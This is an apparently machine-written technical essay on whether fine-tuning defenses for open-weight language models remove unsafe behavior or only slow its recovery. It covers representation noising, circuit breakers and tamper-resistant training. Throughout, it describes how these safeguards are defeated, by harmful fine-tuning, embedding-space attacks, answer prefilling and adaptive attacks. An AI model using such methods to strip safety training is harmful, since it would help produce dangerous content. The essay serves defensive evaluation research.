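# Whether fine-tuning defenses remove unsafe behavior or only increase the measured distance to it

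## Distance to a behavior, and what it would mean to remove it

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its output depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the program on examples. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Developers normally train chat models to refuse harmful requests before release. A determined user who has the weights can usually undo this by training the model further. Researchers have therefore proposed defenses that put a model far from harmful behavior, so that training the behavior back in takes a long time. "Far" has at least four technical meanings in this literature, and they often give conflicting results.

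### A model as a point in weight space

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta that appears in much of this research, has about eight billion weights. These can be treated as the coordinates of a single point in a space of about eight billion dimensions, just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper. Changing any weight moves the point. When the model processes a text, each layer turns the numbers from the layer below into a new list of numbers, called activations. Unlike the weights, the activations change with the input.

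Training needs a score to improve. The usual one is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a chosen set of examples; for language models it is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. The gradient of the loss is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and training takes small steps the opposite way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

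Here θₜ stands for the weights after t updates, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Where the loss bends sharply (high curvature), a large step overshoots, so the learning rate has to be small and training takes more updates.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure, started from an already trained model and run on a smaller set of examples. It may change every weight. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that it may instead change only a small number of added parameters, which makes it affordable for individuals.

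### Why refusal training does not bind the holder of the weights

Capability is what a model can do when someone gets it to try. A model that picks the right answers in a multiple-choice test on dangerous biology has a capability. Propensity is what a model tends to do in given circumstances. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks, but whose tendency to favor a certain gender or age group spoils the result. Refusal is one propensity, the tendency to decline a request that the model could fulfil. For example, a chat model is refusing if it will not write a threatening letter but writes other letters fluently.

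Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn that evaluations of propensity often conflate it with capability or refusal. Work on defenses has the same problem. A model that gives no useful answer to a dangerous question may lack the knowledge, or may have it and decline to answer, and a single low score is not enough to distinguish the two.

Refusal training works mainly on propensity. The model learns to decline to write certain letters but keeps most of what it needs to write them. An attacker who holds the weights can fine-tune on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The loss on these pairs is the harmful loss, and every update that lowers it moves the model toward compliance. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that a few steps of fine-tuning could strip out both refusal and unlearning, which trains a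 model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. In tests by Li and colleagues, even fine-tuning on purely benign examples, with no bad intent, could weaken a chat model's safety training.

In the standard description of the contest, set out in *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), the defender can do nothing after releasing the weights. The attacker then inspects them and chooses the data, the objective, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. The attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still good at ordinary tasks, so a defense also succeeds if the attacker can make the model harmful only by ruining its performance on those tasks. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) excludes attackers with the budget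 to train a comparable model from scratch, since they would hardly need the released one.

A developer cannot undo mistakes in a model once it has released the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a company can patch or withdraw a hosted model, as OpenAI did in 2025 when an update of GPT-4o was excessively flattering. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. Users of an open-weight model can also switch off any filter the developer ships with it, and nobody can monitor what they do.

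Casper and colleagues also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model. If they are right, a defender can only increase the time and money an attack takes, and both are low to begin with. They write that thousands of updates may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Four notions of distance

**Weight distance** is the straight-line distance between two models in weight space. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding weights. Measuring it takes little compute and doesn't require running an attack, but the result gives little information about what the two models do.

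Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's output unchanged for every possible input, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) shows with a line of algebra. But the swap does move the network in weight space, possibly a long way.

The effect of moving a model's weights depends on the direction as well as the distance. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between two trained image classifiers, then moved the first one that far in a random direction. Its accuracy varied only slightly along the way. When they moved it five times as far, accuracy held at first and then dropped sharply. A long move can therefore be harmless or ruinous. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) object on these grounds to using weight distance as a sign of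 successful unlearning. It measures how far the weights moved but not which weights moved, so an update that just ruins the model scores well.

Researchers usually measure distance from the defended model back to the original, but an attacker doesn't need to return there, since any nearby point with low harmful loss will do. In the classical guarantee for gradient descent that Rosati and colleagues use, the number of updates grows with the square of curvature times distance, where distance is measured from the starting weights to wherever training ends up. They note that this distance tends to be short because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks.

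**Activation distance** compares two models' activations on the same input at a chosen layer. It is either the angle between the two activation vectors or the length of their difference. Because the distance depends on the input, a defender can aim for a large distance on harmful texts and a small one on everything else. The result depends on the choice of texts and layer, and it does not measure how later layers use the activations.

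That omission can be serious. A hidden unit whose outgoing connections are all zero adds to the internal state but does not affect the output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar a small network's activations were for different inputs, then compared these patterns of similarity between networks with one hidden layer. The patterns could be nearly uncorrelated in networks that computed exactly the same function and very similar in networks that computed different ones. The mathematics covers networks far simpler than a language model, but *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes related work in which researchers tuned the activations of several layers to reach a preset value of a widely used similarity score while hardly changing the models' behavior.

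**The loss barrier** asks what lies between two models. Mix their weights in proportions 1 − λ and λ, let λ run from 0 to 1, and record the loss of each mixture. Kiss and colleagues, following a 2020 paper by Jonathan Frankle and others, define the barrier between models θ_A and θ_B with roughly equal loss as the worst loss on the way minus the average loss at the two ends:

max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½ [L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

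A barrier near zero means that one model's weights can be gradually changed into the other's without producing a model that performs badly along the way. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), this is common when two models share an early part of their training. A defended model shares all of its original training with the undefended one, so a high barrier between them at least suggests that the defense changed the model drastically.

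A loss barrier is weaker evidence that an attacker will be blocked, because it is measured only along the straight line between two models. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) recounts that Felix Draxler and others found in 2018 that a bent path of low loss can join two separately trained networks even where the straight line between them crosses high loss. In very wide networks, reordering one model's hidden units can also make a large barrier almost vanish without changing what the model computes. And an attacker who fine-tunes follows the slope of the harmful loss and has no reason to stay on the straight line.

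**Steps to recovery** counts the training updates that a given procedure needs to bring a behavior back to a set level. It is the measure closest to what an attacker cares about. Rosati and colleagues base their account of training-time safety on it, so that making a model safe against training means raising the number of updates that harmful fine-tuning takes. However, the count depends on both the model and the procedure, and it can change enormously when the procedure changes.

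Researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had undergone tamper-resistant training, a defense that trains the model against simulated attacks, and tracked its accuracy on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. At the lowest learning rate they tried, 510 updates raised accuracy from 0.290 to only 0.307, which looks like solid protection. But at five times that rate, about 126 updates raised it to 0.609, and at ten times the rate, about 66 updates raised it to 0.638.

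### The distance that counts for an attacker

Because steps to recovery depends on the procedure, the notation should show the procedure. Let θ be the released weights and s a score for the behavior, such as accuracy on a test or the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. Let τ be the threshold at which the behavior counts as recovered. A procedure A fixes everything that the attacker decides before training begins: data, objective, optimizer, learning rate and schedule. Write θₜ(A) for the weights after t updates under A. Then

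d(A) = the smallest t for which s(θₜ(A)) ≥ τ

and d(A) is infinite if the score never gets there. For the attacker described above one should add that ordinary capability must stay above some floor, since a broken model is no prize.

An attacker who is free to choose will use the cheapest procedure available. The cost that matters is therefore

D = the minimum of d(A) over all procedures A that the attacker can afford

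This treats all updates as equally difficult, but an update on many examples takes more resources than an update on few, and harmful data may be hard to find. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as alternative measures of how difficult tampering is. The argument stays the same if we assign a difficulty to each procedure and minimize that instead.

Nobody can compute D, because nobody can list all the procedures. A successful attack A shows that D is no larger than d(A). A failed attack doesn't show whether the next one will fail, so a defender who reports ten failures has ten values of d(A) and no lower limit on D. Conclusions about D therefore depend heavily on the choice of tests.

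A defense produces *inflated distance* when d(A) rises for the tested procedures but D hardly changes. The following table uses invented numbers to show updates to recovery for an original model, two defended versions of it (X and Y), and a model that never had the behavior. To keep the example small, suppose the attacker has the resources for only these three procedures.

| Procedure | Original | Defended X | Defended Y | Never had it |
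|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ (tested) | 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| A₂ (tested) | 30 | 900 | 900 | 500 |
| A₃ (not tested) | 25 | 28 | 1,000 | 450 |
| Minimum, D | 20 | 28 | 900 | 400 |

A developer who tests X and Y with only A₁ and A₂ will report for both that the shortest known attack used to take 20 updates and now takes 900. This is true of Y, but for X it is an artifact of the test, since A₃ succeeds after 28 updates. Comparing with the original model is essential, because otherwise a slow attack can make a defense look strong. Zloczower and colleagues therefore recommend running the same attack on an undefended model.

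### What removal would mean

A defense has removed a behavior if, under the same training, the defended model regains it no faster than a model that never had it would learn it. In the notation above, d(A) for the defended model must be at least as large as d(A) for the model that never had the behavior, for every feasible procedure A. Requiring that the behavior never come back would be too strict, because even a model that never had it can learn it.

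The standard adapts one that *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues) applies to unlearning. The paper applies the same fine-tuning to an unlearned model and a retain-only model, which is trained from the start without the data to be forgotten. The unlearned model should not end up more accurate on the forgotten examples than the retain-only model. This test was feasible because the models were small image classifiers, but retraining a large language model from scratch is usually too expensive.

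In the invented table, Y meets the standard, but X fails it on A₃. X needs 28 updates, compared with 450 for a model without the relevant knowledge, so X probably still had most of that knowledge.

A behavior removed in this sense may still be easy to recover. The ignorant model in the table learns the behavior in 400 updates, which may take an attacker very little effort. How much protection removal can give depends on how hard the behavior is to learn from scratch, which probably differs between capabilities and refusal. Casper and colleagues review attempts to keep harmful material out of the training data. Filtering out whole scientific domains seems to give durable protection, though one such attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. Filtering aimed at simpler propensities, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not seem to give lasting protection. A plausible reason is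 that a model trained without examples of answers to harmful requests can still answer other requests, so it has little left to learn.

Conversely, a defense might leave the knowledge in place and still raise D a great deal by lengthening every route an attacker could feasibly take. The attack would then require much more effort.

Representation noising, circuit breakers and tamper-resistant training may remove an unsafe behavior from the model, make it much harder to recover by any method an attacker could practically use, or make it harder to recover only by the methods their developers tested. When an attack succeeds, we must also ask whether the behavior's return proves that the model had it all along.

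## Defenses that change internal representations: noising and circuit breakers

Representation noising and circuit breakers, both from 2024, increase activation distance on harmful text and leave the model's behavior on ordinary text roughly unchanged. Representation noising is meant to defend against someone who has the weights and fine-tunes them, while circuit breakers are meant to defend against someone who attacks through the input or the activations without changing the weights.

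### The three terms of representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from earlier findings that safety training leaves harmful abilities in a model and merely routes around them. (Domenic Rosati also led the 2026 work on convergence rates described above.) They wanted to take out the information that harmful fine-tuning would otherwise reuse. Their method, RepNoise, needs paired data: 10,000 harmful questions, each with one compliant answer and one safe answer, usually a refusal. It trains the model to minimize

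L = ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent

where α and β are fixed numbers that set the weight of each term.

The stability term is the ordinary language-modeling loss on the safe answers. Keeping it low keeps the model fluent and keeps it refusing.

The ascent term is the same kind of loss, computed on the harmful answers and given a minus sign, so training raises the loss and makes those answers improbable. The simplest version of this mainly changes the last few layers. RepNoise therefore computes the loss at every layer by applying the model's output layer (which turns activations into word probabilities) directly to each layer's activations. In practice it uses the logarithm of this loss, because the raw value can grow large enough to dominate the other terms.

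The noise term pushes activations on harmful answers toward random noise. At each layer, RepNoise collects the activations z from a batch of harmful answers, draws random vectors n from a normal distribution, and measures how different the two sets are with a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(n, n′)] − 2 E[k(z, n)]

Here E is an average over pairs, and k is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. If both sets have the same distribution, the averages cancel and the discrepancy is zero. RepNoise skips the words that the harmful and safe texts share, mainly the question, because a model has to understand a question to refuse it.

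RepNoise seems to need both of its unusual terms, the noise term and the ascent term. Rosati and colleagues scored answers with a classifier that runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). After the strongest attack in their main tests, Llama-2-7b-chat scored 0.73 with no defense and 0.12 with RepNoise. It scored 0.71 with RepNoise minus the noise term and 0.74 with RepNoise minus the ascent term. Stronger fine-tuning attacks, some run by RepNoise's developers, defeated the full method.

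The defense hardly changed the model's scores on general benchmarks, but it made the model more cautious. The model fully complied with 71% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 88%, mostly because it partially refused more of them.

### The information argument

The noise term rests on an argument from information theory. Let X be a harmful text, Z the activations it produces, and Y the words that the model should predict from them. The mutual information between text and activations is

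I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the text before anyone looks at the activations and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the activations were pure noise, looking at them would not help, and the mutual information would be zero. The model predicts Y from Z alone, so a rule called the data processing inequality gives I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z). Activations that carry nothing about the text cannot support predictions that depend on it.

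Rosati and colleagues also prove, using a simplified version of an existing model of training, that starting weights with the least mutual information are the least likely to lead to weights with low harmful loss. To simplify the model, they drop its random part and set another term to zero, but they acknowledge that an accurate estimate would need both. The theorem explains why they chose this loss, but it does not guarantee that a trained model will resist an attack.

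A later result makes the argument hard to take literally. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last position, and that gradient descent preserves this property. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, which found no two prompts with the same activations. If every text has its own activations, then the activations identify the text, so H(X | Z) is zero and I(X; Z) equals H(X), its maximum. Training then does not reduce the mutual information at all. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and plain gradient descent, whereas RepNoise uses a more elaborate optimizer called Adam, so it doesn't strictly cover this case. But it gives no reason to expect that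 a few hours of noising would produce identical activations for texts that have different activations after ordinary training.

The noise term can nevertheless be low, because it compares a batch of activations with a batch of random vectors. The batch as a whole can look like noise even though each text in it still has its own fixed point. Similarly, a well-encrypted letter looks like random characters, but anyone with the key can read all of it.

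So if RepNoise removes information, it can only do so relative to a particular extraction method, by making the activations harder for that method to use. That would still be useful, since gradient descent on harmful examples is also limited in what it can extract. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) similarly treats recoverable information as relative to the decoder used to extract it, and does not try to estimate mutual information itself.

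### Probes and frozen layers

Rosati and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that RepNoise removed information from the model. The most direct comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a weighted sum of a model's activations. The researchers ran 15,000 question-and-answer pairs, half of them unsafe, through each model, averaged the activations at each layer, and trained probes to tell the unsafe pairs from the safe ones. Probes on the RepNoise model were significantly less accurate than probes on the original model, and attacking the RepNoise model did not restore the accuracy.

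However, they ran this test on an earlier version of the defense, with β set to 4, whereas their main results come from a model with β set to 0.001. When they repeated the test with β at 0.001, average probe accuracy was only 0.003 below that of the original model, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The version with β at 4 did poorly against the strongest of their main attacks, with a harmfulness score of 0.65.

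| Setting | Drop in probe accuracy | Harmfulness after the strongest main attack |
|---|---|---|
| β = 4 | clear | 0.65 |
| β = 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
| No defense | – | 0.73 |

Probe accuracy hardly fell in the setting that protected the main model, so these probes did not detect what made the model hard to attack. Accuracy fell more in the setting that gave little protection. Rosati and colleagues suggest that the ascent term is responsible for the removal, since they read β as its weight. Their formula uses β this way, but their printed algorithm attaches it to the noise term, so it is not certain which term's weight they had reduced.

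Such a probe tests whether the activations distinguish harmful text from harmless text, which a model must do in order to refuse. A model could lose all its knowledge of explosives and still recognize a request for a bomb. Conversely, a failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent. *Representation in large language models* holds that the failure of every attempted probe is strong but defeasible evidence of absence, but Rosati and colleagues tried only linear probes.

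*Erased, but Not Gone* applies linear probes to classifiers that have unlearned one class of examples and compares them with a reference model, a classifier retrained without that class. Some of the unlearned models no longer predicted the forgotten class, but probes could still detect it in their activations. In the retrained model, the class was no longer cleanly separable. There is no such comparison for RepNoise, so even the clear drop at β = 4 does not show how close the model came to one that never learned the material.

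Rosati and colleagues also tested which layers the defense needs to change. They froze some of Llama-2-7b-chat's 32 layers while training the defense, then attacked the model with 10,000 harmful examples at the lowest of their main learning rates. The harmfulness score was 0.13 with layers 20 to 31 frozen, close to the full defense's 0.12. It was 0.55 with layers 10 to 20 frozen and 0.73 with layers 0 to 10 frozen, close to the undefended model's 0.74. They conclude that an effective defense has to change the lower layers, and Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion from these results in their 2026 survey.

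One result doesn't fit the otherwise striking pattern. Freezing only the last layer raised the score to 0.67, although freezing the last dozen layers together did no harm. This may be because the defense is so sensitive that changing the random seed can make it fail. The experiment shows which layers the training has to change, but it is much less informative about what those changes do, because changes in the lower layers could just as well obstruct later training as erase anything.

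Rosati and colleagues also applied the output layer to each layer's activations and found that RepNoise lowers the probability of harmful answers fairly evenly throughout the network. Simple gradient ascent on the harmful loss lowered that probability mostly near the end of the network. But RepNoise's ascent term trains the model on this same measurement, so the result mainly shows that the training worked as intended.

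One control experiment in the RepNoise paper provides more evidence about removal than the paper claims. A network with random weights, and therefore no prior knowledge, was trained on the same 10,000 harmful examples. It scored at least 0.82 because it learned to imitate them, and the paper set it aside as an unhelpful comparison. Under the same training, the RepNoise model never scored above 0.13. Something in that model must have hindered the training itself, at least at the learning rates tested, because missing information cannot explain its low scores when the random network started with none and scored much higher.

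### Rerouting harmful activations

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem, which is that refusal training teaches a model to decline at the start of its answer, and an attacker who gets past the first few words often gets the rest. The paper's main technique, representation rerouting, is designed to make the answer break down even after it has begun. It uses a frozen copy of the original model as a reference and trains a second copy on two sets of text, one harmful and one benign.

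Let u be the original model's activation vector for some text at a chosen layer, and v the vector that the new model produces for the same text. The cosine similarity of the two is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On harmful text, rerouting minimizes

L_s = max(0, cos(u, v))

which reaches its lowest value once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. Turning them any further brings no additional benefit. On benign text it minimizes the distance between the two vectors,

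L_r = ‖u − v‖

so that ordinary activations stay where they were. The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_s + α(t/2T) L_r

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and T to 150. The weight on the harmful term therefore falls from 10 to 5 during training, while the weight on the benign term rises from 0 to 5. The procedure took 20 minutes on one GPU.

Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so it rarely produces the activations that accompany harmful answers, which the training needs. Zou and colleagues found that they could solve this by deleting the harmful requests and keeping only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the benign set to preserve the model's ability to refuse. They tried moving harmful activations toward a fixed random direction, as an earlier unlearning method called RMU does, but training for Llama-3 did not converge.

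The activations changed as intended. When the researchers prefilled the model's answer with the opening words of a harmful reply, the cosine similarity between its activations and the original model's dropped sharply starting at layer 10, the first of the two layers the loss acts on. The activation vectors also often became much longer, although the loss does not require this. A model in this state typically produces meaningless text.

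The original results were impressive. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models fulfilled under several types of attack in tests by Zou and colleagues.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain request | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Optimized string of text (GCG) | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Answer already begun | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
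| Optimized input vectors | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Altered activations | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%, but the Llama-3 model refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%. An earlier version of Mistral, trained against one attack (GCG), still fulfilled 31.7% of harmful requests on average and lost far more of its general ability.

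Zou and colleagues describe their aim as removing the model's ability to produce harmful output, rather than patching individual weaknesses. However, the loss only requires activations at layers 10 and 20 to point in a new direction, and the training modifies only layers 0 to 20. The later layers keep their original weights, including any that contribute to a harmful answer, but now receive input they cannot use. Harmful text also remains identifiable after rerouting, because, as Zou and colleagues point out, the altered activations are easy to detect. They suggest that a developer could use a probe to detect when a circuit breaker has tripped and stop the answer.

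### A quarter turn

A large activation distance need not mean that information is lost. Suppose a layer has three units and a harmful text gives the activation vector (1, 0, 0). A fixed 90-degree rotation R that turns this vector into (0, 1, 0) lowers its cosine similarity with the original from 1 to 0, which minimizes the harmful term in the rerouting loss. The vector moves √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 times its own length, yet the inverse rotation R⁻¹ restores it exactly. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, replacing W with WR⁻¹ makes the network compute what it did before.

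A second harmful text, B, has activations (0.6, 0.8, 0). We can now compare the turn with a change that sends both texts to the same point.

| | Text A | Text B | Cosine with original | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Turned | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0 | 1.41 |
| Merged | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 |

The turned and merged versions are equally far from the original, both by cosine and by distance. But after the turn, A and B are as far from each other as before, and one fixed operation restores both. After the merger, later layers cannot distinguish A from B using these activations. Activation distance alone therefore does not show whether a defense has moved information or destroyed it.

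This example illustrates the measure; it doesn't describe what rerouting learns. A real circuit breaker changes the length of the vectors as well as their direction, and it has to leave benign text in place, whereas a single rotation applied to everything would move benign text too. Undoing it may be far harder than undoing a rotation. Still, the general point comes up in real models. *Beyond Fixed Directions* notes that cosine similarity measures geometry, not computation, so a rotated representation can implement the same algorithm. In the experiments of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, harmfulness stayed linearly readable in a model that researchers had trained against a probe, even though the direction a fresh probe used to detect it had turned by up to about 90 degrees.

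### The embedding-space attacks of 2024

Within months, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, retested the two released models with the type of attack in the "optimized input vectors" row above. A language model first converts each word or word fragment into a vector, called an embedding. In an embedding-space attack, the attacker adjusts these vectors directly, instead of choosing words, until the model begins to comply. This requires access to the model's internals but leaves its weights unchanged.

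Zou and colleagues had reported attack success rates of 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama-3. Schwinn and Geisler suspected that the attack had been set up badly, because unrestricted attacks of this kind normally succeed every time in other fields. They replaced the optimizer and chose a more sensible starting point, which raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7% without extra computation. When they also collected 20 responses to each request during the attack, the rate reached 100% on both models. Part of this last increase comes from giving each request 20 chances, but an attacker could do the same. They also checked samples by hand and found that the automatic judge had, if anything, undercounted successes.

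The same attack reached 100% on three ordinary models without circuit breakers: Llama-2-7b-chat, Vicuna-7b and an early Mistral-7B. The 100% figure therefore does not show that circuit breakers are worse than other safety training, and it does not rule out that they help against weaker attacks. However, the reported robustness to embedding-space attacks came from a weak test, which overstated the distance to unsafe behavior even though the attack involves no fine-tuning.

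The attack never changed the weights, which is especially important for deciding whether the defense removed the unsafe behavior. The attacker optimizes the input only until the model starts to agree, and the model itself writes the harmful answer that follows. The released circuit-breaker models must therefore still have been able to write such answers. However, the judge did not check whether the answers were as accurate as those of the original models, so some knowledge could have been lost.

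Zou and colleagues had called the embedding attack "unrealistically strong", and they are right about models that users can reach only through a company's servers. Schwinn and Geisler agree. They see the attack mainly as a threat to open-weight models, and otherwise as a way to check robustness claims that look too good to be true.

### Later tests, and what the defenders promised

Later attacks through ordinary text are harder to dismiss, because they don't require the weights. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 defenses, including circuit breakers. None of the 12 was robust, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most of the defenses had found success rates near zero. They deliberately allowed the attacks large amounts of computing power, so the results show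 that a determined attacker can beat the defenses but give little indication of how much work circuit breakers add.

Circuit breakers do seem to add some protection. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* tests the released Llama-3 model against attacks that misuse a feature for forcing a model's output into a fixed format. Circuit breakers made these attacks less successful with no apparent loss of usefulness, but they failed when the researchers combined the format trick with an optimized prompt. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, lists the possibility of bypasses specific to the altered representations as the method's main limitation.

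Zou and colleagues limited their claims for circuit breakers to harmful output in single-turn conversations, under attacks on the input or the activations. They did not claim that the model would withstand retraining of its weights, and nothing in their loss simulates it. Later fine-tuning tests by other researchers matter to anyone considering releasing a circuit-breaker model openly, but it would be unfair to judge the original claims by them. RepNoise can fairly be judged by such tests because its purpose was to resist fine-tuning.

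## Defenses trained against simulated tampering

Whereas RepNoise changes a model's activations in the expectation that fine-tuning will then fail, tamper-resistant training uses fine-tuning attacks to train the defense. The developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model and adjusts the original so that the attacked copy stays safe. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* calls its method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) and tests it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against attackers who can change any weight but have limited computing power.

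### One round of TAR

TAR starts from a model that already has some safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, the developers used a method that pushes the model's activations on each word of a hazardous text toward a random vector assigned to that word. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. Copy the current weights θ and choose a simulated attack.
2. Fine-tune the copy for 64 updates, as that attacker would.
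3. Score the attacked copy on hazardous texts that the simulated attacker did not train on.
4. Work out how the attacked copy's weights should change to improve the score, and apply that change to the original weights, together with a change that preserves ordinary ability.
5. Discard the copy.

The versions for hazardous knowledge went through 750 rounds. In symbols, TAR minimizes

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

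Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, E is the average over attacks, and L_TR is the score, which is low when the attacked copy is safe. The two λs are fixed coefficients. L_retain is the language-modeling loss on harmless text, plus the squared distance between the model's current activations on that text and its activations on the same text before the rounds began. To save computing time, the developers scored the copy at several points during the 64 updates, so one simulated run counted as attacks of different lengths.

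Step 4 relies on an approximation. Suppose that the attack is a single update with learning rate α on the harmful loss L_h, so that the attacked weights are θ′ = θ − α∇L_h(θ). The exact gradient of the score with respect to the original weights is then

(I − αH) ∇L_TR(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the harmful loss, which describes its curvature. TAR drops the term αH, and for a 64-update attack it drops one such correction per update, because computing them for billions of weights may not be feasible. Each round therefore proceeds as if the attack would move the weights by the same amount from any starting point. It takes no account of how a change in the released weights would alter the attack itself.

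### Scoring the attacked copy

One way to train a defense is to maximize the attacker's loss, as an earlier method, MLAC, did for smaller models. In TAR's experiments with this objective, the attacker's loss was very high for the first few updates and then fell. A model can have a very high loss because it is confidently wrong, and a few updates may be enough to correct that. Maximizing the loss without a limit can also make training diverge.

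They wanted a loss that stays high along the whole attack, so for hazardous knowledge they chose entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words:

H(p) = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

Entropy (H, unrelated to the matrix above) is highest when every word is equally likely. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 words and word fragments, so the maximum is ln 128,256 ≈ 11.76. At that point the model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 128,256, and the attacker's loss is also 11.76. High entropy after an attack therefore means the attacker has made little progress. During training with this score, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high at all 64 updates.

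In the refusal setting, the attacked model should still produce a coherent answer, namely a refusal, so an evenly spread output would be the wrong target. TAR instead uses the loss from direct preference optimization, a standard way of training a model to prefer one answer to another. For a harmful request with a refusal r and a harmful answer h, the loss is

−ln σ( b [ ln(p(r)/p₀(r)) − ln(p(h)/p₀(h)) ] )

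where p is the probability under the attacked copy, p₀ the probability under the original base model, b a positive constant, and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the attacked copy becomes more inclined to refuse, relative to the base model. The developers acknowledge that this does not necessarily keep the attacker's loss flat.

### The original tests

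For biosecurity, the developers ran 26 fine-tuning attacks three times each, with 500 updates per run, and measured accuracy on the WMDP questions, where random guessing gives 25%. They ran 24 attacks each for chemical security and cybersecurity. In the table, ordinary ability means accuracy on general-knowledge questions outside the hazardous field.

| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
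|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| RMU, average after attacks | 64.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
| TAR, before attacks | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR, average after attacks | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Ordinary ability, undefended | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary ability, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

No earlier defense in the comparison had results nearly as good after attacks. However, the defense lowered ordinary ability by about 10.6 points, averaged over the three fields. A smaller weight on the tamper-resistance term reduced this drop to about 5 points in the biosecurity model, but raised the average accuracy after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

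TAR helped much less with refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks on a small set of harmful conversations, the TAR model fulfilled an average of 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 84.8% for the same model with circuit breakers. Before any fine-tuning attack, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary one (31.4% against 14.7%), and its score for conversational ability had dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

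The averages present the biosecurity results favorably. An attacker needs only one procedure that works, so the relevant figure is the worst of the 26 results, and a mean of 35.2% can obscure a few serious failures. Some of the attacks must also have been weak, since the other defenses withstood a few of them. The developers had added some attacks to the list because those attacks broke earlier versions of TAR, and then improved TAR, so the list was not an independent test.

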